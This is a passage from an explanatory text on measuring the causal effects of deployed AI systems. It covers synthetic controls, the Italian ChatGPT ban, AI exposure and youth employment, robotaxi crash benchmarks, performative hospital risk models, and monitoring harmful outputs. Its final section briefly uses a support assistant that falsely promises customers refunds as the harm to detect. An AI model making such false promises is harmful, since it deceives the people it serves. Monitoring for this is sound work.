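The usual measure of fit is the root mean squared gap before launch. If it was 1.5 points, a gap of 2 points afterwards means little. A good fit can also be luck, especially with many sites and few periods, so the analyst should choose the weights using the earlier months and check them on the last few before launch. Some desks can't be matched at all. For example, if a desk solves 85% of its tickets and every other site solves less, no weighted average of those sites can reach 85%.

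To judge whether the gap could be chance, the analyst repeats the procedure for each unexposed site as if it had launched, much like using fake launch dates to test a trend. If the assistant had an effect, the ratio of the gap after launch to the gap before should be larger for the launching desk than for the other sites. With 19 other sites, the launching desk has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first if the assistant does nothing and any site was equally likely to launch. With three other sites, the chance is 1 in 4, so the example above cannot provide strong evidence however well the lines match.

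Sites that adopt their own AI tool have to leave the comparison group from that date. Self-selection also remains a problem, because matching sites on their past doesn't explain why one launched a tool and the others didn't.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

After Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked access from Italy for about four weeks while other European countries kept it, which allowed a rare comparison between countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that Italian users' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. They also used synthetic controls for web searches and for traffic on Tor, an anonymity network, and found evidence that Italians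 got around the block.

It is hard to believe that banning a chatbot that had been public for four months caused a fall of half. The two days also came in the week before Easter, so any difference between Italian and other European holiday habits would look like an effect of the ban. The results were different in a later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users. For a short time, less experienced Italians produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

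The recovery is ambiguous too. Programmers may have learned to manage without ChatGPT, or they may have regained access through the workarounds, since they could choose whether to obey the ban even though they had no say in whether their country imposed it. If they regained access, the comparison no longer measured how they worked without ChatGPT.

### Jobs that AI could do

Few countries now lack chatbots, so economists who study employment often compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, an American payroll company. Its main sample contains 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that appear in the records continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

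In the August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations was 11% lower than in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. In the other three-fifths it was 10% higher. The update's headline figure comes from dividing one by the other:

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%

This comparison is a difference-in-differences in proportions. The gap for young workers was 15% in data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

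Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these descriptive facts and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Their figures show that the parallel trends assumption fails. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth rose by 13 points during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by 30 points. They argue that the end of a temporary boom explains only the first 13 points of the fall, because relative employment was back at its earlier level by November 2022. But the first 13 points of the fall took about 29 months and the next 17 took about 43, so the decline was no faster after ChatGPT appeared than before. Its timing alone is therefore weak evidence that AI caused it.

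Adjusting for education weakens the result. Without controls, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, the figure falls from 19 points to 6, which is indistinguishable from zero. The lower figures are more accurate if something other than AI hurt educated workers starting their careers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge learned in school, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

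The result may also depend on the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth lost 13 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the loss was only 2 points, and the interval around that estimate includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, and changes to the survey's weights may explain part of the difference.

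Some of the statistical models have also become less stable. With the same filters as in August 2025, the estimate for the most exposed fifth, adjusted for shocks to each firm, shrank from −11.7 log points to −5.3 (p = 0.26). In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

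### Remote work and interest rates

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began to rise months before ChatGPT appeared. The payroll data give little support to this explanation, since adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the 18-point gap. However, the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

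Remote work is harder to separate from AI because the same occupations are exposed to both. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, find a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two kinds of exposure. They use records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries. When each exposure is modeled separately, a rise of two standard deviations predicts a fall of about 5 points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both enter the same model, the remote-work effect remains and the AI effect shrinks sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

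The arithmetic of a hidden confounder explains how this can happen. If both exposures are measured in standard deviations and r is their correlation, a model that leaves out remote work estimates

AI coefficient = true AI effect + r × true remote-work effect

If AI had no effect and remote work lowered the junior share by 5 points, the model would still show AI lowering it by 0.77 × 5, or about 3.9 points (treating the rank correlation as an ordinary one). The formula also applies in reverse, so if only AI had an effect, part of it would appear to come from remote work.

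The timing somewhat favours remote work as the explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, before ChatGPT. By 2025, the junior share of new hires was 1.5 points lower than in 2019 for each standard deviation of AI exposure. About 0.6 points of that decline had already appeared in 2022, which was nearly over when ChatGPT was released. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same model on ADP data, they got the opposite result, with the AI effect growing and the remote-work effect disappearing. The two data sets therefore don't settle which explanation is right.

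Interference can exaggerate the gap between occupations even if AI causes it. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people. AI removes ten exposed jobs, and five of the people who would have held them take less exposed jobs. Exposed occupations then employ 90 young people and less exposed ones employ 105, a gap of 14%, although exposed employment fell by 10% and total employment by only 2.5%. The 19% therefore cannot be converted into a count of lost jobs.

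### People who use chatbots and people who don't

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in a job, but many people in exposed jobs may not use it. In late 2023 and 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of AI, and linked the answers to official employment records. Lambert and Schindler report that the study found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The 2025 version of the study ruled out average effects larger than 1%, even though users reported saving about 3% of their time.

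People who choose to use a chatbot may already be on a different career path, so comparing users with non-users risks bias. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also used the fact that some employers encouraged chatbots and others did not. This resembles a randomised encouragement, but nobody assigned the policies at random, and an employer that encourages chatbots may also be growing faster or training its staff better.

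Small effects on existing workers are compatible with the American payroll pattern. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, pay may not change for people who already have jobs, and a comparison of users with non-users leaves out the people who were never hired. Interference could also hide an effect. If AI makes a whole occupation's work cheaper and everyone's pay falls by 1%, the comparison shows no effect because users and non-users lose the same share of their pay.

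The Danish results describe the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. Repeating the comparison will get harder because non-users become fewer and more unusual as use spreads. METR had a similar problem when it ran short of developers willing to work without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it is promising to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but they warn that firms choose when to adopt, may change their hiring in anticipation, and affect one another through the wider market.

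### Robotaxis and human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has no randomized control group, so researchers compare its crash rate with a benchmark built from records of human driving. An early peer-reviewed analysis by Kusano and colleagues found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million driverless miles, against 2.8 for the human benchmark. Their 2025 follow-up covered 56.7 million miles and reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, though that figure is based on very few crashes. Both studies describe older software and a smaller service than Waymo runs today.

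The result depends heavily on the benchmark. Suppose a robotaxi company has 48 injury crashes in 20 million miles on city streets, or 2.4 per million miles (95% interval about 1.8 to 3.2).

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Robotaxi rate in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All roads, police records | 2.0 | 20% higher |
| City streets only, police records | 3.0 | 20% lower |
| City streets, adjusted for unreported crashes | 4.5 | 47% lower |

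The first row makes the robotaxis look worse than they should, because human drivers cover many miles on motorways, where crashes are rarer. The second row compares driving on the same kind of road, but the human benchmark lies within the robotaxi's interval, so the company cannot yet claim to be safer. The third row assumes that police records miss a third of human injury crashes while the company reports all of its own. This correction may well be right, but it helps the company's case most and rests on an estimate of unreported crashes, so a careful study gives the result with and without it.

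The unit of counting also affects the comparison. When two cars collide, the police record one crash, but two drivers were involved. Dividing the number of these crashes by the miles all cars drove therefore gives half the rate at which drivers have them. If a company counts every such crash involving one of its cars, its cars would look twice as dangerous as others even if they had these collisions at the same rate.

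In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against using official crash reports to rank companies. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars, but some reports are incomplete or duplicate one another, and they don't include the miles driven. California's reports of disengagements, when a self-driving system being tested hands over control, are also hard to compare. Developers choose different roads and testing strategies, so a low count may only mean that the driving was easy.

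A study that divides crashes by miles avoids the second gap in the crash reports, but its results still apply only where the cars drove. Lin and colleagues say such studies should match geography, road type and operating conditions. Operating conditions can introduce self-selection. If a company suspends service in heavy snow, its crash rate leaves out miles that human drivers still cover. Interference is also possible. If a robotaxi brakes sharply and two cars behind it collide without touching it, the company's records may not include the crash.

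Waymo, which was involved in the analysis, has detailed mileage data that the public databases lack, but it also has a stake in the findings. Lin and colleagues don't regard this as a reason to dismiss the results, but they ask for open methods and independent replication where possible.

People can also disagree about which human drivers to use as the benchmark. An average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers is suitable for judging whether replacing today's traffic with robotaxis would prevent injuries, but it is too low a standard for someone who wants a robotaxi to match a sober and attentive driver.

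Comparing death rates requires far more driving than comparing injury rates. If human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash before it could say with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

Outside benchmarks for other AI systems have the same weaknesses. If the support desk compares its 74% with an industry average of 71%, the gap may exist only because other firms have harder tickets or define "solved" more strictly.

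### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

An analyst can't prove that a comparison is free of hidden confounders, but can calculate how strong one would have to be to overturn the result. For the two support desks, the estimated effect is 2 points after six months. To produce that gap without the assistant, the desks would have had to drift apart by a third of a point a month. That is over three times the drift seen before launch if their earlier trends differed by no more than 0.1 points a month. If those trends had differed by half a point a month, the estimate would be weak evidence that the assistant had an effect.

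A specific suspect allows a more specific statement:

bias = difference in how common the cause is × effect of the cause on the outcome

Suppose a change in the product raises the chance of solving the affected tickets by 10 points. To explain the whole 2 points, the share of tickets it affects would have to be 20 points higher at the first desk than at the second. If the change raised the chance by only 5 points, the gap in shares would have to be 40 points. The manager can ask whether any change since launch was that uneven.

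For regressions with many units, Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value gives a single percentage:

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error. If a regression across 200 support teams has a t of 4 and 196 degrees of freedom, f is 0.286 and RV is about 25%. A hidden cause could reduce the estimate to zero if it explained 25% of the remaining variation in both the teams' adoption of the assistant and their results.

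Such a percentage is hard to judge on its own, so analysts often compare it with the effect of the strongest known confounder. In the payroll study, adjusting for education removed 9 of the 18 points, so another confounder of the same strength would remove the rest. Lambert and Schindler ran formal tests of this kind on their data and report that remote work remained a stronger predictor than AI exposure.

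Crash rates call for a ratio instead. If R is the larger rate divided by the smaller, the E-value is

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

In the third row of the robotaxi table, R is 4.5/2.4, or 1.9, and E is 3.2. To explain the entire difference, a hidden condition would have to be 3.2 times as common in human driving as in robotaxi driving and also multiply the risk of a crash by 3.2. If either factor were smaller, the other would have to be larger. At the upper end of the robotaxi's interval, E falls to 2.2.

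The E-value covers only confounding and assumes that both rates are correct. If police records miss 10% of human drivers' injury crashes instead of a third, that change alone lowers the benchmark from 4.5 to 3.3 and the E-value from 3.2 to 2.1.

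## Measuring a system that changes the outcome it predicts

Hospitals use software to predict which patients will deteriorate, die or return soon after discharge. Doctors act on the predictions, and when they act well, the predicted event often doesn't happen. Researchers call this performativity, meaning that a system's output changes the outcome people later use to judge it. This complicates monitoring the software by checking how often its predictions come true, a method that seems to need no control group.

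### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients as likely to need an unplanned readmission within 30 days. Without a follow-up appointment, 40% of them would come back. Doctors arrange follow-up for 80% of them, which halves their risk. The hospital then observes a readmission rate of

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24%

The model's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the event. If the hospital requires a PPV of at least 30%, the model will fail that test even though it works. The 760 recorded false alarms include 160 patients who stayed out of hospital only because they were treated.

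The model looks worse the more doctors trust it, and its observed PPV falls below 30% once they treat more than half of the flagged patients. The monitor can also miss a real decline. Suppose the model deteriorates so that only 30% of flagged patients would return if untreated, and doctors lose confidence and treat 40% of them. The observed rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 15%, which is again 24%.

A hospital that knows the untreated risk still doesn't know how much the model helps, because doctors would have treated some of these patients without a warning. If they would have treated 30% of them, the hospital must distinguish three rates.

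| Situation | Readmission rate among these patients |
|---|---|
| Nobody treats them | 40% |
| No model, and doctors treat 30% on their own judgement | 34% |
| Model in use, and doctors treat 80% | 24% |

The 40% describes the model's accuracy. The model's benefit is the difference between 34% and 24%, or 100 readmissions avoided. Treatment that patients would have received without the model prevented the other 60.

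An early-warning system's measured accuracy can fall as it helps more patients. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, where a risk score alerted rapid response teams. Deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. A monitor that counted each death as a correct warning would have rated the score as less accurate. It is uncertain whether the alerts caused the fall, because the study is a before-and-after comparison. The raw figures imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, but the study reports 18% after adjusting for patients' risk, so part of the fall seems to come from a change in the patients.

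Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. Suppose a model flags patients as unlikely to survive, and 60% of them would die even with full treatment. If doctors give half of them full treatment and the other half only palliative care, and everyone in the palliative group dies, the observed death rate is 80%. The model then appears more accurate than it was, because 20% of the flagged patients died when treatment would have saved them.

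### What a retrained model learns

A low observed PPV does more damage if the hospital retrains the model on the same records. In those records, 24% of patients like these were readmitted. If the new model doesn't account for the follow-up they received, it estimates their risk at 24%, which is below the 30% threshold for a warning, and stops flagging them. Doctors go back to treating 30% of them, and the readmission rate rises to 34%. The next retraining puts them above the threshold again, so the warnings may stop and restart with each update. Whenever the warnings are off, there are 100 extra readmissions per 1,000 patients.

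Leaving some patients unscored, as in the holdouts described earlier, keeps a model from changing their outcomes. The effect is harder to contain when hospitals run several models, because a holdout for one model may include patients whose care another has influenced. Michigan Medicine's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* points out that death may follow sepsis, so a model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also changes the records from which a later model would learn to predict death.

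### Recovering the untreated risk

*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that including treated patients in an evaluation causes outcome bias, because treatment changed what happened to them. Judging the model only on flagged patients who weren't treated can introduce selection bias, because doctors don't choose whom to treat at random.

Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients consist of two equal groups, and doctors treat 95% of the sicker group and 65% of the other.

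| Group | Patients | Risk if untreated | Left untreated | Readmitted among the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 500 | 60% | 25 | 15 |
| Less sick | 500 | 20% | 175 | 35 |

Among the untreated, 50 of 200 are readmitted, or 25%, although the true untreated risk is still 40%. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each group's count by the probability that doctors left its members untreated:

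15/0.05 + 35/0.35 = 300 + 100 = 400 readmissions per 1,000 patients

The result is right, but three-quarters of it depends on 15 people. If doctors had treated every sicker patient, there would be no untreated patients to represent that group, and the calculation would be impossible. Every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment, a requirement statisticians call positivity. A good model makes this requirement harder to meet, because doctors who trust the model rarely ignore its clearest warnings.

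The weighting also assumes conditional exchangeability, which here means that the hospital knows why doctors chose as they did. If a doctor skipped the follow-up because a patient's daughter is a nurse but didn't record that reason, the untreated patients are healthier than the calculation assumes, and the data would not reveal the error.

Another approach starts from the effect of the treatment. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* separates the model's influence on treatment from the treatment's influence on the outcome. In the simplest case, with the same treatment effect for everyone, the untreated risk is

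observed rate / (1 − share treated × reduction in risk) = 24% / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 40%

In simulations, the paper's method recovered the true PPV and other accuracy measures from badly biased records. At a real hospital, the result depends on how accurately the treatment effect is known. If follow-up cuts risk by 30% instead of 50%, the same observed rate implies an untreated risk of about 32%, which is barely above the floor.

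### Three ways to monitor a readmission model

Monitoring repeats such a calculation as patients arrive, and the hospital has to decide what should set off an alarm. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares the options for a model like the one above. The paper's model predicts each patient's risk both with and without a follow-up appointment within five days.

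The most familiar criterion requires average PPV and negative predictive value (NPV, the share of patients predicted to be safe who stay out of hospital) to remain above fixed limits. A stricter one applies separate limits to subgroups chosen in advance, so that bad results for a few patients don't go unnoticed in a good average. The strictest requires that the model not be overconfident for any kind of patient. A model that predicts a 10% risk for patients who return 20% of the time fails this criterion, even if its average PPV and NPV are above the limits.

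The hospital can test each criterion on ordinary records or randomise patients between follow-up and no follow-up, and the assumptions it has to make depend on which it chooses.

| Criterion | Assumptions with ordinary records | Assumptions with randomised follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Average PPV and NPV | Positivity and conditional exchangeability | Positivity, which the hospital can guarantee |
| PPV and NPV in each subgroup | Positivity and conditional exchangeability | Positivity, which the hospital can guarantee |
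| No overconfident predictions | Conditional exchangeability | None |

With ordinary records, the PPV and NPV criteria also need a preliminary study of how doctors respond to the model, done after launch but before monitoring begins. The overconfidence test doesn't need this study because it compares each prediction with what happened under the treatment the patient received, so it needs no weights. But an alarm from this test is hard to interpret, because the model may have deteriorated or may have been slightly wrong about a small group from the start.

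Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden change, after 500 patients, in how risk relates to patients' characteristics. Across twelve scenarios, they varied the size of the change (10 or 20 percentage points), the patients it affected, and whether it applied to risk with or without follow-up. They used control charts, which the next section explains, and set the alarm limits to keep the chance of any false alarm over 4,000 patients at 10%. A chart that ignores treatment doesn't guarantee that rate, because doctors' behaviour can raise or lower its alarm rate.

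The uncorrected chart was the fastest of all when the change affected every patient, but among the slowest in some other scenarios. Its speed is not a reason to prefer it, because the chart was partly picking up the model's influence on treatment. PPV had already dropped at deployment, when doctors began to act on the predictions.

Among the corrected charts, the overconfidence test was consistently the most likely to detect the change, and its lead tended to be larger when the change was smaller or affected fewer patients. Randomised data sped up detection when the change concerned the option that doctors rarely chose, because more patients were assigned to it, but slowed detection when the change concerned the common option, because fewer were.

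Feng and colleagues conclude that testing for overconfidence with ordinary records would be reasonable in this case, perhaps after recalibrating the model. That conclusion depends on conditional exchangeability, which held by construction because the simulated doctors chose treatments according to the model's predictions and had no private reasons. The simulation shows which chart is quickest when the assumption is true, but a hospital would still have to decide whether its own records include what its doctors know.

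### Randomising the warning at launch

A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by showing the warnings for only a random half of flagged patients during the first weeks. The software still scores the other half but hides their scores, and their doctors treat them as usual. Comparing the two halves shows how the warnings affect patients, and the hidden half shows how accurate the model is under usual care. In the example, 34% of the hidden half are readmitted, so the model meets its 30% minimum, and the warnings lower the readmission rate by 10 percentage points.

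The argument for making this the default is that hospitals otherwise keep programmes without knowing whether they work. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid Cycle Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) describes how NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, began running quick randomised tests of its existing programmes in January 2018. The paper argues that before-and-after analyses are seldom convincing, so ineffective programmes continue for years. A launch is a good moment for such a test because no doctor yet relies on the warnings.

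A short trial is enough if the effect is large. To detect a fall from 34% to 24% with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false positive, each half needs

n = 7.84 × (0.34 × 0.66 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.10² ≈ 319 patients

A hospital that flags 100 patients a week would enrol all the patients it needs in under seven weeks and have the last results a month later. But if the warnings lower the rate by only 2 percentage points, each half needs about 8,700 patients and enrolment takes more than three years. A small hospital that wants to detect modest effects would have to pool its results with those of other hospitals.

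Evaluators can randomise clinics instead of patients when staff share patients or the programme is too complicated to switch on for one patient at a time. *Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions* (2024) describes a trial that introduced extra care at 48 UCLA Health clinics, in four randomised waves, for patients flagged by an AI model. Potentially preventable hospital admissions fell. The trial tested the model and the extra care together, so a simpler way of choosing patients might have worked as well.

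### Objections to short trials

A doctor who sees warnings for half her patients may respond to them differently than if she saw them for all. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models decision-makers whose response to a prediction depends on how often they have seen predictions before. In its worked example, a trial that ignores this underestimates the effect of giving predictions consistently. A trial can also overestimate the effect. If a hospital's nurses can make 40 follow-up calls a week, they may keep up with every warning in a trial that gives warnings for half the patients, but fall behind after the full launch. Randomising doctors or wards instead of patients solves the first problem but requires a larger trial. It may not solve the second if all the wards share the same nurses.

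Medical definitions and models can both change during a trial. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, gives the example of sepsis, whose official definition changed in 2016. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. Such changes are a good argument against long trials and a weaker one against six-week trials. But a hospital that runs a six-week trial still has to decide what to do after each update, and the result can't show whether doctors will start ignoring the warnings in the second year.

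The ethical objection is stronger here than for the support desk, because the hospital's software has already marked a patient as being in danger and nobody tells her doctor. If the warnings work as in the example, about 32 more people in the hidden half are readmitted than if the hospital had shown every warning. But if the warnings do nothing, a hospital that skips the trial will arrange 50 extra follow-ups a week, perhaps for years, and take the time from other patients. For readmissions, a brief trial seems the better choice. A trial is much harder to defend for warnings of cardiac arrest. In that case, the hospital could randomise only patients with scores near the threshold and show every warning for an extreme score.

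In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) recommend observational methods when randomisation is impossible, with sensitivity analysis to allow for hidden confounders. They suggest that hospitals may need "safe micro-randomization" for models that change often, because even trials that adapt as they go may not keep up. Micro-randomisation usually means making many small random choices, such as whether to show a particular alert, instead of assigning each patient to a group once.

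### Bounds from records before launch

A hospital that can't randomise may still be able to calculate the best and worst results a new model could have. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, show how to do this by running the model on old cases whose right answer is now known. They assume that a correct alert never makes the outcome worse and a wrong one never makes it better. They also assume that staff who see no alert behave exactly as before.

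Suppose the model reads chest X-rays for pneumonia, and the outcome is the share of patients who recover within a month.

| Patients in the old records | Share | Recovered then | Possible recovery with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Correct alert | 5% | 60% | 60% to 100% |
| Wrong alert | 5% | 90% | 0% to 90% |

The old recovery rate was 88.5%. Taking the worst case in every row gives 84% and the best case gives 90.5%, so the model could lower recovery by at most 4.5 points or raise it by at most 2. In general,

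lower bound = old rate − share of wrong alerts × their old recovery rate

upper bound = old rate + share of correct alerts × (1 − their old recovery rate)

The old rate always lies between the two bounds, so bounds from pre-deployment records alone can rule out a large harm but can't show that a model helps. Even if the model never raises a wrong alert, the lower bound only equals the old rate, which shows that the model does no harm.

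Zhang and colleagues tested the method on partly simulated data about bail decisions. The outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, rewarded defendants' appearance in court and deducted a small penalty for requiring bail. For a cautious model, which alerted judges to defendants with a risk score above 3, the bounds were 0.624 and 0.764, a width of 0.140. For an aggressive model, which alerted them to any score above 1, the bounds were 0.349 and 0.803, a width of 0.454. The true values were almost the same, 0.696 for the cautious model and 0.695 for the aggressive one. The aggressive model's bounds were wider because its alerts covered 80% of defendants, compared with 28% for the cautious model, and the old records don't show how judges would respond to the extra alerts.

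An earlier method that didn't use the assumption about correct alerts gave widths of 0.281 and 0.802. Adding a randomised trial of the cautious threshold to the simulation also reduced the width for the aggressive one, from 0.454 to 0.331. A hospital that starts with a cautious threshold and briefly randomises it would therefore learn something about bolder settings it hasn't tried.

These assumptions can fail. A doctor who comes to rely on the model may look less carefully at an X-ray without an alert, and the bounds don't account for pneumonia missed this way. Zhang and colleagues provide tests that can expose false assumptions, but the tests compare models that have already been through a trial, so a hospital with only old records can't use them. The method also requires that predictions don't change the right answer. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, since an alert doesn't change whether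 a patient has pneumonia, but not for readmission after launch, when treatment changes whether the patient is readmitted.

### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

Before choosing among these corrections, a hospital may want to know whether performativity is a problem at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that an organisation can run before it trains a model. The organisation assigns high or low predictions to cases at random, waits for the outcomes, and compares the two groups. Random assignment is necessary because a good model gives high predictions to people who were already at greater risk, so the groups' outcomes would differ even if the predictions had no effect.

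If the event occurs at rate a₀ after one prediction and a₁ after the other, their estimate of the cases needed in each group, at the 5% level, is

N = 3.84 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

For rates of 34% and 24%, N is about 158. This is about half the 319 in the trial above because the formula gives the size at which the expected result only just reaches significance. About half of tests of that size would miss a real effect, so anyone planning one should double the figure. For rates of 25% and 24%, N rises to about 14,200. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the cases that a given budget can't resolve "regions of indistinguishability", and suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate where the effect is subtle and testing is costly or unethical.

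They also applied the test to data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). Even in the men's data, the test detected the effect in only 52% of samples of 100,000, because the effect was tiny and clicks were rare.

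A negative result doesn't rule out performativity. If a high-risk label helps half the patients and harms the other half equally, the overall rates match and the test finds no effect. A more basic problem in a hospital is that some very sick patients would be labelled safe at random. This could mislead their doctors, whereas hiding the real scores for a few weeks would leave doctors with their own judgement. For systems already in use, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, describes CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a method that aims to distinguish changes in the data caused by the model from those with outside causes.

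## Detecting rising harm from logs, samples and user reports

The support desk can tell whether its assistant falsely promises refunds more often than before without a counterfactual, but it needs a reliable estimate of the rate and a rule for deciding when the rate has risen enough to act on. Estimating the rate takes care because serious failures are rare and the software that searches for them makes mistakes. The rule has to allow for chance, since anyone who checks every week will eventually see a rise that is only random variation.

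### When a review finds no cases

Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen replies and find no false promises. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n replies contains no harmful ones, we can be about 95% confident that the rate of harmful replies is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 3,000 clean replies are enough to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean replies, or 10,000 hours of review at two minutes each.

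If the sample contains one case, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the desk would need about 4,700 replies to make the same claim about its limit. With two cases, the bound is about 6.3/n and the desk would need about 6,300 replies.

The smallest possible sample is therefore a poor choice, because a safe system will often fail the test. If the assistant's true rate is 0.5 per 1,000, half the limit, a sample of 3,000 replies has only a 22% chance of containing no false promises. The desk should plan for a larger sample and decide beforehand how many false promises it will tolerate.

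The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every case. If they miss one in five, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. It also assumes that draws are independent, and twenty replies from one long conversation are not independent.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Few companies can pay people to read 300,000 conversations, so most use a classifier, such as the graders in OpenAI's deployment simulation, to screen them first. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it does not flag. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99.5%. A million conversations then divide as follows.

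| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.59% of conversations, nearly six times the true rate, and only 15% of the flags are real. An analyst who knows both error rates can recover the truth:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

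(0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 / 0.895 = 0.1%

When harm is rare, a small error in the specificity estimate can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If specificity is really 99.4% and the analyst still enters 99.5%, the formula gives 0.21%, twice the true rate. If it is really 99.6%, the formula gives a rate below zero. To measure specificity with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, the company would need people to label about half a million harmless conversations by hand, which is the work the classifier was meant to avoid.

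It usually takes less work to have people check the flags. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 5,895 flagged conversations and confirm 153, the company can estimate that 0.59% × 15.3%, or 0.09%, of all conversations are both flagged and harmful, with a 95% interval of about 0.077% to 0.103%. This estimate leaves out the harmful conversations that the classifier missed. Measuring those takes the most review, because in this example only 1 in 10,000 unflagged conversations is harmful, so reviewers could easily read 10,000 of them and find no harm. A company that reports only confirmed flags should call the result a minimum.

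The raw flag rate also responds weakly to a rise in harm. If true harm doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the flag rate goes from 0.59% to 0.68%, an increase of only 15%. A small drop in specificity would have the same effect, for example if a new model writes in a style that the classifier wrongly flags more often. The company therefore has to repeat the human check after every change to the model, the classifier or the mix of users.

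### Testing again every week

Once the desk has a usable count, it still has to decide which rises are more than noise. It expects 10 complaints a week about false promises and could test each week's count at the 5% level. But even if the underlying rate never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The desk could instead pool all the data since launch and retest the total each time. The chance of a false alarm then rises more slowly, but after ten evenly spaced tests it is still about 19% instead of 5%, and it keeps climbing with further tests.

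Dividing the 5% by the number of looks solves this, but each test then has to be so strict that it misses moderate rises. A better approach is to let small excesses add up. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is a method from factory quality control that keeps a running total of how far each count lies above a reference value:

total this week = max(0, last week's total + complaints − reference value)

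The total never goes below zero, so a long quiet spell cannot build up credit that hides a later rise. The reference value lies between the normal level and the level the desk wants to detect. For counts with a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events, the best choice for telling 10 a week from 15 is

(15 − 10) / ln(15/10) = 12.3

The desk sets its alarm limit at 10, and the complaints arrive as follows.

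| Week | Complaints | Complaints − 12.3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
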